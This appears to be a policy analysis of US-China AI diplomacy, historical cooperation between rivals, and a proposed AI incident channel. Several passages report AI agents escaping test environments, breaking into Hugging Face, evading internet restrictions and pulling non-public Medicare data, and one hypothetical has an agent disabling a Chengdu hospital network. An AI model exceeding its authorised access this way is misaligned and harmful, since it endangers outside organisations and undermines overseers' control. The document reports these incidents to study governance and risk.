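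None of these models includes Sheehan's worry that, without talks, each government will wrongly assume the other has abandoned safety. In the models, every player correctly predicts how cautious its rivals will be, or at least knows the odds, so there is no such mistake for talks to correct. If American and Chinese officials misjudge each other's precautions, telling each other what precautions they take could reduce risk without revealing much about capability.

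### What companies did in 2026

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that a joint pause would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get, as Fudenberg and Koh recount in *Racing to Ruin*.

The following month Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which had pledged that the company would pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A new version, in force from 24 February, dropped the pledge. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The leader in the model of Armstrong and colleagues similarly takes more care when its lead is longer.

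Researchers disagree about how much a promise by one company achieves. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn found in a 2026 working paper that if one company can convincingly commit to caution, its competitors should slow down too, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. In Gan's model, competitors slow down only partly, so the promise achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone. Either way, competitors have to believe the promise, and they have less reason to believe the next one after Anthropic removed its pledge by rewriting its own policy.

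Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work that summer without any agreement. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took a two-week pause in the training that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

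OpenAI went further in September. After an agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access, the company said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, as well as their use with tools. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when the company was confident it had additional safeguards. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model planned for release in October, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

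These decisions are evidence that competition does not make caution impossible. OpenAI had close rivals and still gave up a release. But most of the pauses with a known length lasted only weeks, and several covered only part of a company's work. The pauses also followed incidents that had already embarrassed the companies or revealed a specific fault. Anthropic's old pledge, which it gave up, would have required it to stop before anything went wrong, for as long as the safeguards were missing.

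The shelved release also shows how risk compensation could result from a sensible decision. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra from customers because it feared what the model might do. If someone gave the company a better way to keep agents within their limits, it would probably release the model, and many people would start using a more capable system. Under the break-even rule, whether total risk then rose or fell would depend on how much safer the method made each agent and how many more agents people ran.

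Companies are an imperfect guide to what governments would do. A company that loses to a domestic competitor loses money and perhaps its independence, while a government that loses a race for military AI may fear for the country's survival. That fear means higher enmity, which in all these models creates at least as much pressure to cut corners. Companies also have customers who can leave after an accident, and in the summer of 2026 they disclosed incidents that a military laboratory could have kept secret.

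Governments have one advantage, since each could make all the companies in its country pause together. That would leave two main parties, each unsure of the other, instead of a dozen or more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when no team knows its capability, going from twelve teams to two lets each choose up to six times as much safety. But the two remaining parties would be the most hostile to each other.

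## Whether cooperation survives quarrels over other matters

A separate agenda on AI risk is of little use to two hostile governments if a quarrel over another matter, such as Taiwan, can end it. Rivals have tried before to keep cooperation on shared problems apart from their other disputes, including in nuclear crises, naval encounters, space flight and climate change. Some of this cooperation continued through invasions, but some stopped within days of a politician's visit.

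### The line between Washington and Moscow

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, John Kennedy and Nikita Khrushchev had to bargain through slow and formal diplomatic channels. That December the United States proposed a direct link, and the two governments signed an agreement on it in June 1963. According to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements*, they chose teleprinters over telephones so that leaders would have time to read a message carefully before replying.

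The Moscow-Washington hotline survived every later quarrel of the Cold War. Miller (2020), in *Nuclear Hotlines*, writes that it had stayed operational since 1963. The two governments used it almost two dozen times during the Six-Day War of June 1967, when they backed opposite sides. The Americans used it to explain movements of their Mediterranean fleet that could have looked hostile. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, also used it to apply pressure, warning that the fighting "may bring us into a clash". Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, argue that Moscow used it much more broadly than the 1963 agreement had intended.

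Leaders can also keep a hotline without using it. In November 2024, a day after Vladimir Putin lowered Russia's threshold for a nuclear strike, the Kremlin said that its hotline with Washington was not in use, according to Reuters' *Kremlin says Russia-US hotline to deflate crisis not in use* (2024). Putin's spokesman said that the two presidents had a newer protected channel, but that it had not been used recently either. According to TASS's *Moscow-Washington hotline not in use now* (2024), Putin had last spoken by phone with an American president on 12 February 2022, twelve days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

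The American and Russian militaries set up a new hotline at the start of the war in Ukraine to avoid accidental clashes. By late November 2022 they had tested it regularly but used it only once, when the Americans raised concerns about Russian operations near critical infrastructure in Ukraine, according to Reuters' *U.S., Russia have used their military hotline once so far*. But contact between senior commanders had stopped in autumn 2021, and the two countries agreed to restore it only in February 2026, according to gCaptain's *US and Russia Reestablish Military Hotline After 3 Years of Silence* (2026).

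Other governments have refused calls in protest. In February 2016 South Korea closed an industrial park it ran jointly with North Korea, and the North stopped answering the telephone lines between them for almost two years. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

### Rules for warships

American and Soviet ships and aircraft harassed one another for years during the Cold War, sometimes causing damage or deaths. On 25 May 1972 the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It set rules for how ships and aircraft should behave near each other and required the two navies to meet every year to discuss violations.

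The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 strained the IncSea agreement. The following April, the US Navy complained of eight incidents around the USS *Harlan County*, a ship it had sent to watch Soviet exercises. Winkler (2022), in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*, recounts that the head of the Navy considered postponing the annual meeting, due in Moscow in May. A Pentagon legal adviser, M. J. Cifrino, objected that the Soviets could then claim a breach of the agreement. He added that the United States should use the meeting to complain and seek redress. The Americans attended but showed their displeasure by skipping the lavish excursions outside Moscow.

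The procedure worked again after Soviet forses shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, in September 1983. The Soviet Navy interfered with American and Japanese ships trying to recover wreckage. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) reports that the United States protested through the agreement and the interference stopped.

The first break came in 1985, when the navies held their annual meeting about six months late. A Soviet sentry had killed an American officer, Major Arthur Nicholson, in East Germany that March. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Weinberger Scuttles Sense*, US defence secretary Caspar Weinberger ordered the meeting to go ahead without social events, over the Navy's protests, and the Soviets then withdrew. They had tolerated a similar gesture in 1980. In Winkler's account for the U.S. Naval Institute, however, Weinberger postponed the meeting himself.

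Talks between the U.S. and Russian navies were interrupted again after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. The Moscow Times' *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Talks on Avoiding Accidental Clashes* reports that they resumed in June 2015, 19 months after the previous meeting in November 2013. The U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021) shows that the navies were still meeting in May 2021, nine months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The meetings have therefore been less reliable than the rules, which remained in force after the invasion.

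### A joint experiment and a space station

The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is better evidence that rivals can start technical work on verification than that they can keep it going through a quarrel. American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and Bucknall and colleagues credit the work with helping progress on arms control agreements. But the two explosions were only about four weeks apart, and relations were improving at the time.

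Cooperation on the International Space Station has survived much worse quarrels. After Russia annexed Crimea, NASA suspended most contacts with Russia but exempted the station. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Americans and Russians continued to live on the station together, and that autumn each country's spacecraft carried members of the other's crew.

Neither Russia nor the United States could easily have left the International Space Station over Ukraine. The Russian part has engines that keep the station in orbit, and the American part supplies the Russian part with electricity. A government that left would soon have endangered its own astronauts and an expensive laboratory.

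### Climate and the channels China suspended

In January 2021 John Kerry, President Joe Biden's climate envoy, called climate a "critical standalone issue" that the United States and China could keep separate from their disputes over trade and human rights. Beijing rejected the idea the next day, according to The China Project's *Beijing rejects idea of climate as ‘standalone issue’ in U.S.-China relations* (2021). The Washington Examiner's *Kerry bets on setting aside confrontation with China to combat climate change* quotes Zhao Lijian, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, as saying that cooperation in one field was unlike flowers that "can bloom in a greenhouse despite winter chill".

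The United States kept trying to separate climate from its other disputes with China. Kerry's adviser Jonathan Pershing told lawmakers that July that climate and human rights were things "we can separate out", CNN (2021) reported, and the climate talks had so far avoided subjects such as forced labour in the making of solar panels. On 1 September China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, told Kerry that the United States wanted climate cooperation to be an oasis, but that an oasis surrounded by deserts would sooner or later turn to desert too, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Wang Yi Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2021).

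Wang presented this as something that would happen by itself, but his own government could decide whether to keep talking, so his remark was a threat as well as a prediction. Beijing carried it out eleven months later. In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. *The Ministry of Foreign Affairs Announces Countermeasures* (2022) lists eight measures that China took in response on 5 August. China cancelled military talks between theatre commanders, on defence policy and on safety at sea. It also suspended climate talks and cooperation on narcotics, transnational crime, legal assistance in criminal cases and the return of illegal immigrants.

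Some of these channels reopened sooner than others. Biden and Xi agreed to resume the climate talks after only three months, when they met in Bali that November. They agreed to restore the military talks a year later, at Woodside in California. Senior officers then spoke in December 2023, and the defence policy talks resumed in January 2024, about 17 months after China cancelled them, according to the U.S. Air Force's *U.S., Chinese military officials resume talks on operational safety*. A joint working group on narcotics also began meeting that January. In November 2026 Xi told Trump that cooperation on narcotics, the return of immigrants and online fraud had produced good results, Global Times (2026) reported.

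The Chinese and American governments discussed nuclear arms control in November 2023, and Washington wanted a second round of expert talks. Beijing refused on 17 July 2024, saying that repeated American arms sales to Taiwan had "seriously compromised the political atmosphere", according to DW's *China halts US nuclear arms talks over Taiwan weapons sales* (2024). The refusal didn't prevent Biden and Xi from agreeing four months later on a sentence affirming that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

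The United States has also suspended talks in this way. In 2021, Biden and Putin revived a dialogue on strategic stability, which dealt with nuclear risks. The State Department suspended it within two days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, according to Arms Control Today's *Russian-U.S. Arms Dialogue Remains Uncertain*.

### What might explain the difference

| Cooperation | Who runs it from day to day | What a government loses at once by stopping | What happened in a quarrel |
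|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian space station | Space agencies | Safe use of a station it helped build | Continued after 2014 and 2022 |
| US–Soviet hotline | Technicians, though leaders decide whether to use it | Fast contact in a crisis | The link lasted, but leaders sometimes didn't use it |
| US–Soviet naval agreement | Naval officers | A way to stop dangerous manoeuvres | Rules stayed in force, but the 1985 meeting took place six months late, and after Crimea the navies went 19 months without meeting |
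| US–China military talks | Defence ministries | Little, until an encounter goes wrong | China cancelled them in 2022, and the policy talks resumed after 17 months |
| US–China climate talks | Political envoys | Little | China suspended them in 2022 for about three months |
| US–China arms control talks | Diplomats | Little | China refused a second round in 2024 |

A government seems least likely to stop cooperating when stopping would quickly hurt it. Climate change harms China too, but missing a few meetings has no noticeable effect there. Suspending counternarcotics cooperation hurt the United States more than China, because the United States wants China to stop the export of chemicals used to make fentanyl. This made the suspension a useful way for China to protest.

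Meetings are also convenient signals because everyone notices when a government cancels them, and it can easily restore them later. Leaving and rejoining the space station would be harder. Leaders can then present the restored meetings as an achievement at their next summit, as Biden and Xi did at Woodside.

The benefit of putting technicians in charge is harder to judge. Hampton Roads Naval Museum (2018) notes that the naval agreement benefited from being run by naval officers, some of whom might have to apply its rules at sea. The meetings were private, and American documents for them were stamped for American and Soviet eyes only. A Soviet admiral once admitted that one of his pilots had broken the rules and said the pilot would be punished. An American delegate thought the Soviet Navy also valued the agreement because it set the service apart from the rest of the Soviet armed forces.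 But Weinberger still overruled the US Navy in 1985.

American experience with China suggests that good design is not enough. In 1998 the American and Chinese defence ministries signed a maritime safety agreement that borrowed much from the 1972 naval agreement, including private annual consultations. Beijing cancelled this channel, among others, in 2022. The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests that an agreement between ministries carries too little weight in the Chinese system, since the central government has repeatedly ordered the defence ministry to break off contacts, usually over Taiwan. The 1972 agreement was between the American and Soviet governments, although naval officers ran it.

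*Managing Sino-U.S. Air and Naval Interactions* (Redden and Saunders, 2012) argues that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on naval rules because both feared that an incident would escalate, their surveillance operations had become increasingly alike, and relations were improving. None of these factors was strong enough between the United States and China. Chinese forces harassed American surveillance ships and aircraft near China's coast to make those missions more costly and risky, so the danger was useful to Beijing. Chinese leaders also thought they could manage the risk of escalation. After an American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided in 2001, military contacts stopped for more than a year.

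The 1998 agreement had vaguer rules than the agreement it was modeled on, so its design may have contributed to its failure. But a procedure for preventing accidents works poorly when one side wants the other to fear an accident. Redden and Saunders point out that existing international rules covered these encounters well enough, and that China chose when to follow them.

These cases are too few to settle the question, and they are not a random sample, because writers on cooperation between rivals tend to remember the famous agreements that lasted. Every case here that held also involved Moscow, while the ones Beijing broke all involved disputes with Washington over Taiwan or a military collision. The difference could therefore come from the country as much as from the kind of cooperation. Two facts count against explaining everything by country. The United States suspended its talks with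 Russia in 2022, and China's list of countermeasures that year did not include the leaders' hotline Beijing and Washington had set up in 1998.

### What to expect for AI

An AI incident channel would probably still exist after a serious quarrel, because it has more in common with the hotline and the naval agreement than with the climate talks. A government that closed it would lose warnings about a rival's malfunctioning systems, while keeping it open would require very little. Both countries have also built AI agents that escaped their test environments, so each has reason to want warnings from the other, much as both navies wanted protection from dangerous manoeuvres.

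Officials might not use a hotline for AI incidents during a quarrel over another matter. If an American AI agent disrupted a Chinese power company during a crisis over Taiwan, officials in Beijing might refuse the call for the same reasons that China's defence minister refused one in 2023. Routine contact might make a refusal less likely. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to open Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which exchange notices required by arms control agreements and are separate from the leaders' hotline. Staff who send ordinary notices every week can treat the next one as routine without a president's permission. By contrast, South Korea and China have reportedly used their military hotlines only a handful of times since 2008 and never tested them in a simulated crisis.

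Admissions would also be harder to keep private in an AI channel. The naval reviews allowed an admiral to concede a fault without it appearing in the press, but AI companies and their victims often disclose incidents themselves. An official whose government has already publicly denied responsibility would find it difficult to admit it over a confidential line.

AI expert talks look much easier to suspend. Nobody is immediately worse off if experts miss a meeting, and cancelling one sends a visible message. The breaks in the US-China talks that resumed after 2022 suggest a suspension could last from a few months to well over a year. A long break matters more in AI than at sea, where ships and the rules for avoiding collisions change slowly. If AI hacking skills doubled every four months, as McGuire estimates, they would grow about 19-fold during a 17-month break. The experts might then have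 to start again with new tests and new models.

Leaving chips out of the AI talks protects the talks from only one kind of dispute. Xi still asked for cooperation on AI safety three days after Washington tightened its chip rules in November 2026, although his ministries objected to the rules. Beijing broke off talks in 2022 and 2024 because of American conduct over Taiwan, which no agenda for AI experts can control. The incident channel would be safer if it didn't depend on the AI talks, because Beijing could then cancel the meetings in protest and still answer a warning.

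## What the US and China have agreed on AI since 2023

The American and Chinese governments have discussed AI risk on and off since November 2023. Within about a month of every meeting, one of them restricted the other's access to technology, raised tariffs or drafted new controls. The talks are therefore a test of whether the two governments can keep AI risk separate from their disputes over trade and technology.

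### From Woodside to Lima

Biden and Xi met at Woodside on 15 November 2023 and agreed that their governments would hold talks on the dangers of AI. The Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister seemed serious about creating an emergency channel. Xi agreed to the talks even though the US Commerce Department had tightened its controls on advanced chips four weeks earlier.

US and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024 to discuss only AI. Of all the meetings so far, this one had the most clearly separate agenda, but it was also the most affected by export controls, because the Chinese delegation turned the conversation to them. On the same day, the Biden administration announced higher tariffs on Chinese goods, including semiconductors. The meeting produced no agreement and had no second round.

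Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, has said that Chinese officials suspected a trap and also found talk of runaway AI "a bit abstract" and not very relevant to how China was using the technology. If they feared a trap, the Geneva meeting suggests that either side can bring up chips whatever the agenda. If they were merely uninterested, they may have used the time for something they cared about more, and a later meeting could go better. In July 2026 Xi publicly warned about loss of control, which suggests that at least the lack of interest has faded.

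In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their written summaries. The commitment covers only that decision, so either country could still use AI to detect missiles, for example. This is narrower than keeping AI out of nuclear command and control, which is how the Los Angeles Times describes the accord.

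Sixteen days after the Lima meeting, the United States restricted sales of advanced memory chips to China and added 140 companies to a trade blacklist. The next day China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in chips and weapons. Neither government withdrew the nuclear statement. But the statement hadn't set up any meetings that either government could cancel in protest, so its survival is weak evidence that AI talks can continue through a dispute.

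### The lapse of 2025 and the return of talks

Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue, but that it didn't seem particularly interested. The two governments held no official AI dialogue in 2025, but US chip policy still changed. In April Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence, and in July it agreed to let sales resume. Progress or failure in AI talks therefore didn't drive these changes.

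In spring 2026, alarm in Washington and Beijing over Claude Mythos revived the idea of an emergency channel, even though the White House science office had in April accused Chinese actors of "industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models by training on their outputs. The office did not accuse the Chinese government of endorsing the campaigns. Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a US think tank, still saw "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

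Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. The following Tuesday, China's Foreign Ministry confirmed that he and Xi had agreed on a dialogue between their governments (South China Morning Post, 2026). The summit did not produce the emergency channel. Four weeks later, Washington ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its newest models. By September, the two governments had signed nothing on AI, and the chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were not being shipped, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026).

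The plans for the new dialogue also covered competition. In July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that officials would discuss the risks of powerful models and the tensions over the AI race. Asia Times (2026) expected intellectual property protection to be near the top of the agenda. It also reported that some Chinese commentators suspected Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand.

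The first session took place in New York on 20 September, during trade negotiations led by Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in one sentence at the end of a report about trade. Four days later a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry called the session the countries' first dialogue on AI "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

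The new dialogue began inside the trade talks, with the same two men in charge of both. Within a week, the New York session led to a published agreement on AI that doesn't mention chips. In Geneva, by contrast, participants in a specialised meeting on AI ended up discussing export controls. Evidently, a separate meeting on AI risk doesn't guarantee that participants will keep to that subject, and they can produce a separate text on AI without one.

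### Two texts from Washington

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on the 25th, and the Chinese State Council published its own the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the passages on AI from both.

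| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides agreed on its establishment |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

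The American and Chinese passages are so alike that officials probably drafted them together. The most visible difference is what they call the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports the White House's announcement that both countries would call it "super intelligence". The Chinese text still calls it AI. A less obvious difference over the date affects what would count as keeping the promise. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese.

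Neither passage mentions chips, open-weight models or military uses of AI. Neither mentions AI agents that act out of control or cyberattacks by non-state groups, although Bessent had said before the summit that the two sides were discussing both, according to the Arabic news site Arab48. The governments also did not announce which incidents they would report or when the channel would open.

AI was one item in a larger package that also included tariff cuts, a forum on investment and American complaints about shortages of Chinese rare earths, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The passages on AI contain no conditions about these other items, so on paper China did not make its cooperation on AI depend on trade or chips. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications.

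Trump and Xi did not seem to agree on much else. Before their talks on 24 September, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the US Department of Justice). Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump also said China held the same position. On the day of the talks, however, Xi called for safeguards to keep AI under human control, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump's description of the Chinese position was misleading, which is a reason for caution about his later account of what Xi agreed to in Shenzhen.

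### The chip rule of 16 November

On 10 November Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the coming summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. He said it was meant to guard against shared risks and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times. He also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release, which would be their most substantial subject so far.

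Six days later, the Commerce Department issued its interim rule on advanced chips. The rule restricts the chips and servers that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. It also increases scrutiny of processor exports to several third countries, through which chips might reach Chinese users.

The Commerce Department issued the rule, but the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. Bessent runs the Treasury and leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so he was responsible for much of the latest restriction on China's technology when he was about to discuss shared risks with China. He may be able to keep the two subjects apart, but Chinese officials can't protest about chips to one American negotiator and discuss AI safety with another.

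On 17 November Beijing threatened countermeasures if Washington pressed ahead, but it did not call off the meeting. The next day Xi welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

China had reasons for restraint that had nothing to do with AI safety. A truce in the trade war was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and Trump seemed more willing than others in Washington to extend it. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, said that "Trump is Xi's best option" and that China needed to stop a spiral of export controls. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* adds that officials in Beijing blamed the new rule on divisions within Trump's administration. That view gave them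 good reason to stay on friendly terms with Trump, whatever they thought of the rule.

### What each side reported from Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met on 19 November. According to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (Xiong, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against the security risks of AI and ensure that it always stays under human control. Xinhua also reports that Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their relationship as a whole.

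Xinhua's account doesn't mention chip controls or military AI. Xi may have raised the chip rule in private, since he asked both sides to "address each other's concerns" on trade. But he publicly asked for cooperation on AI without making it conditional on the chip rule. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, told The Straits Times that he wasn't surprised by how little there was about chips or competition, because Beijing was stressing the broader direction of the relationship.

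The next day, US officials began describing the results to journalists, though the government had not yet published its own account. Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported on 24 November that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Public knowledge of it therefore comes from Bessent.

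Bessent also described the agreement in different ways. He first said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. He then said AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no major operation should begin without a person involved. The first version would cover a drone choosing a target or a missile defence system firing at an incoming rocket. The later versions might cover only the decision to start an attack, after which the machines could choose their own targets.

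Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so they can act before an enemy does. He thinks governments must define which decisions stay with people, or commanders under pressure will come to rely on AI's recommendations. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or be monitored.

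On either reading, the Shenzhen understanding covers more than the Lima statement, which dealt only with nuclear weapons. But both governments put the Lima statement in writing. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen understanding does not include what Xi promised about drones, and Bessent has no authority over American weapons.

Reports that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails" are based on Trump's own remarks, not a document. On the day of the meeting, he told NBC that he and Xi thought guardrails were a good thing, at least at a minimal level. Asked what that meant, he said they hadn't gone into definitions, according to HuffPost Greece, which relied on Reuters. Headlines made this sound firmer. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), for instance, presented the remark as an agreement to establish guardrails.

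Trump went further at the White House on 20 November, saying that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when officials would negotiate them. Xinhua's account mentions no guardrails. Eight weeks earlier Trump had said that neither he nor Xi wanted any, so his word alone is not good evidence of what Xi accepted. It is better evidence that Trump had changed his mind, or at least his public position.

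At the same briefing, Trump said he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and would accept selling it none. He did not make chip sales depend on whether China cooperated on AI.

It is unclear whether the session that both governments had promised for November took place. Xinhua's account of Shenzhen doesn't mention one, and the Reuters and Bloomberg reports on Bessent's interview describe an understanding between the presidents but no meeting of experts. The governments may have counted the presidents' conversation as the promised session, officials may have met without announcing it, or the session may have been delayed. The presidents' conversation would have been a poor substitute for the discussion of testing that Bessent had described, because two heads of state are unlikely to compare ways of evaluating a model.

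### Separate, or too thin to disturb?

The restrictions did not stop the meetings, and the meetings did not stop the restrictions.

| Meeting | Result on AI | Competitive measure close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Woodside, November 2023 | Agreement to hold talks | US tightened chip controls four weeks before |
| Geneva, May 2024 | None | US announced tariffs on the same day |
| Lima, November 2024 | Statement on human control over nuclear use | US tightened chip controls 16 days after, and China banned mineral exports the next day |
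| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement to hold talks | US restricted foreign access to Anthropic's newest models four weeks after |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, and agreement to set up an incident channel | China drafted export controls on 40 technologies three weeks after |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Spoken understanding on military AI, and talk of guardrails | US restricted rented chips three days before |

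One reading is that the governments have learned to keep the two subjects apart. The best evidence is that in Shenzhen, Xi asked for cooperation on AI risk even though Beijing had a new grievance about chips, and unlike the Chinese officials in Geneva, he did not publicly link the two. Bessent's remark that the military understanding has "nothing to do with competition" suggests that Washington also wants to keep them apart.

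Another reading is that the agreements survived competition because they contain so little. As of late November 2026, no public agreement required either country to change how it builds, tests or releases a model. The presidents twice agreed mainly to hold talks. The incident channel had no opening date, and each country probably wanted people to control its nuclear weapons even without an agreement. On this reading, China left the AI agreements in place because they restrained neither country and it had nothing to gain by abandoning them.

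That last step is doubtful. The AI dialogue's lack of substance can explain why Washington felt free to tighten the chip rule three days before a summit, since it had no valuable agreement to lose. But it doesn't explain why Beijing didn't use the dialogue to protest in November, because even a dialogue with little substance would have been as convenient a target as the climate talks were in 2022.

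A better explanation is that China was protecting the trade truce and its relationship with Trump, and the AI dialogue benefited. This would also explain why both governments could leave the dialogue with the officials who run the trade talks. But it would mean that the dialogue is not really separate, because it would depend on the wider US-China relationship, much as China's foreign minister said of climate cooperation in 2021. It could then fail for reasons unrelated to AI.

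The end of the trade truce on 10 January will help to show which explanation is right. The AI dialogue has some independence if it continues after the truce lapses, but it was part of the trade relationship all along if both stop together. China's response to the chip rule could also be informative. China had suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States until late November. Restoring the ban while continuing the AI talks would show that Beijing can retaliate over technology without using the AI talks to do so. The new US Congress may test this again after it takes office in January, because Democrats have signalled that they will press for stricter chip controls.

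Even if the talks survive such events, the agreements would have to become more specific to show that the talks are worth preserving. Trump and Xi were due to meet for a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If both governments published the same sentence on military AI there, and defined a "major" operation, the understanding would no longer depend on Bessent's account of it. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that the test of the summits is whether officials can turn what the leaders agreed into working arrangements, so that presidents don't have to settle every dispute themselves.

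A request for something hard to give up, such as the other government's test results on an unreleased model, would reveal the most about whether the two countries can discuss safety separately from technology. If China agreed to such a request from the US, and kept sending results after the next American chip rule, that would be strong evidence that they can. If China asked for chips in return, the two governments would again be bargaining over safety and technology together.

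## What an incident channel and other joint measures require

Exchanging test results on unreleased models is a long way off. The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September is closer, but by 17 November neither government had said publicly who would staff it, what would count as an incident or what should happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

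Paul Triolo told VOA that each government first needs domestic rules requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The two governments then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other, and they will probably need dedicated technical staff.

Suppose an American company is training an AI agent and, without anyone ordering it to, the agent gets out of its test environment and disables the network of a hospital group in Chengdu. Doctors lose access to patients' records, and ambulances have to go elsewhere. Kyle Chan of Brookings told VOA that the channel would probably deal with incidents of this kind, and gave the similar example of an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

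### Finding out whose agent it was

The hospital knows within minutes that its network is down, but not why, and the company may know even less. OpenAI did not work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until 20 July 2026, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

Detection took much longer in Australia, where nothing stopped working. An internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the entry to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI told the government on 10 September, 84 days later, and said it had found no evidence that the agent reached individual patients' records.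 Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline of the delay, based on documents released in the Australian parliament.

| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| From the entry until OpenAI's security team had recorded it | 18 June to 12 August at the latest | 55 |
| From then until OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
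| From the email until the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials knew | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI found the incident while searching the records of billions of past test and training runs. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might have gone undiscovered if the company had not reported it, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day on the search, which a small developer could not afford.

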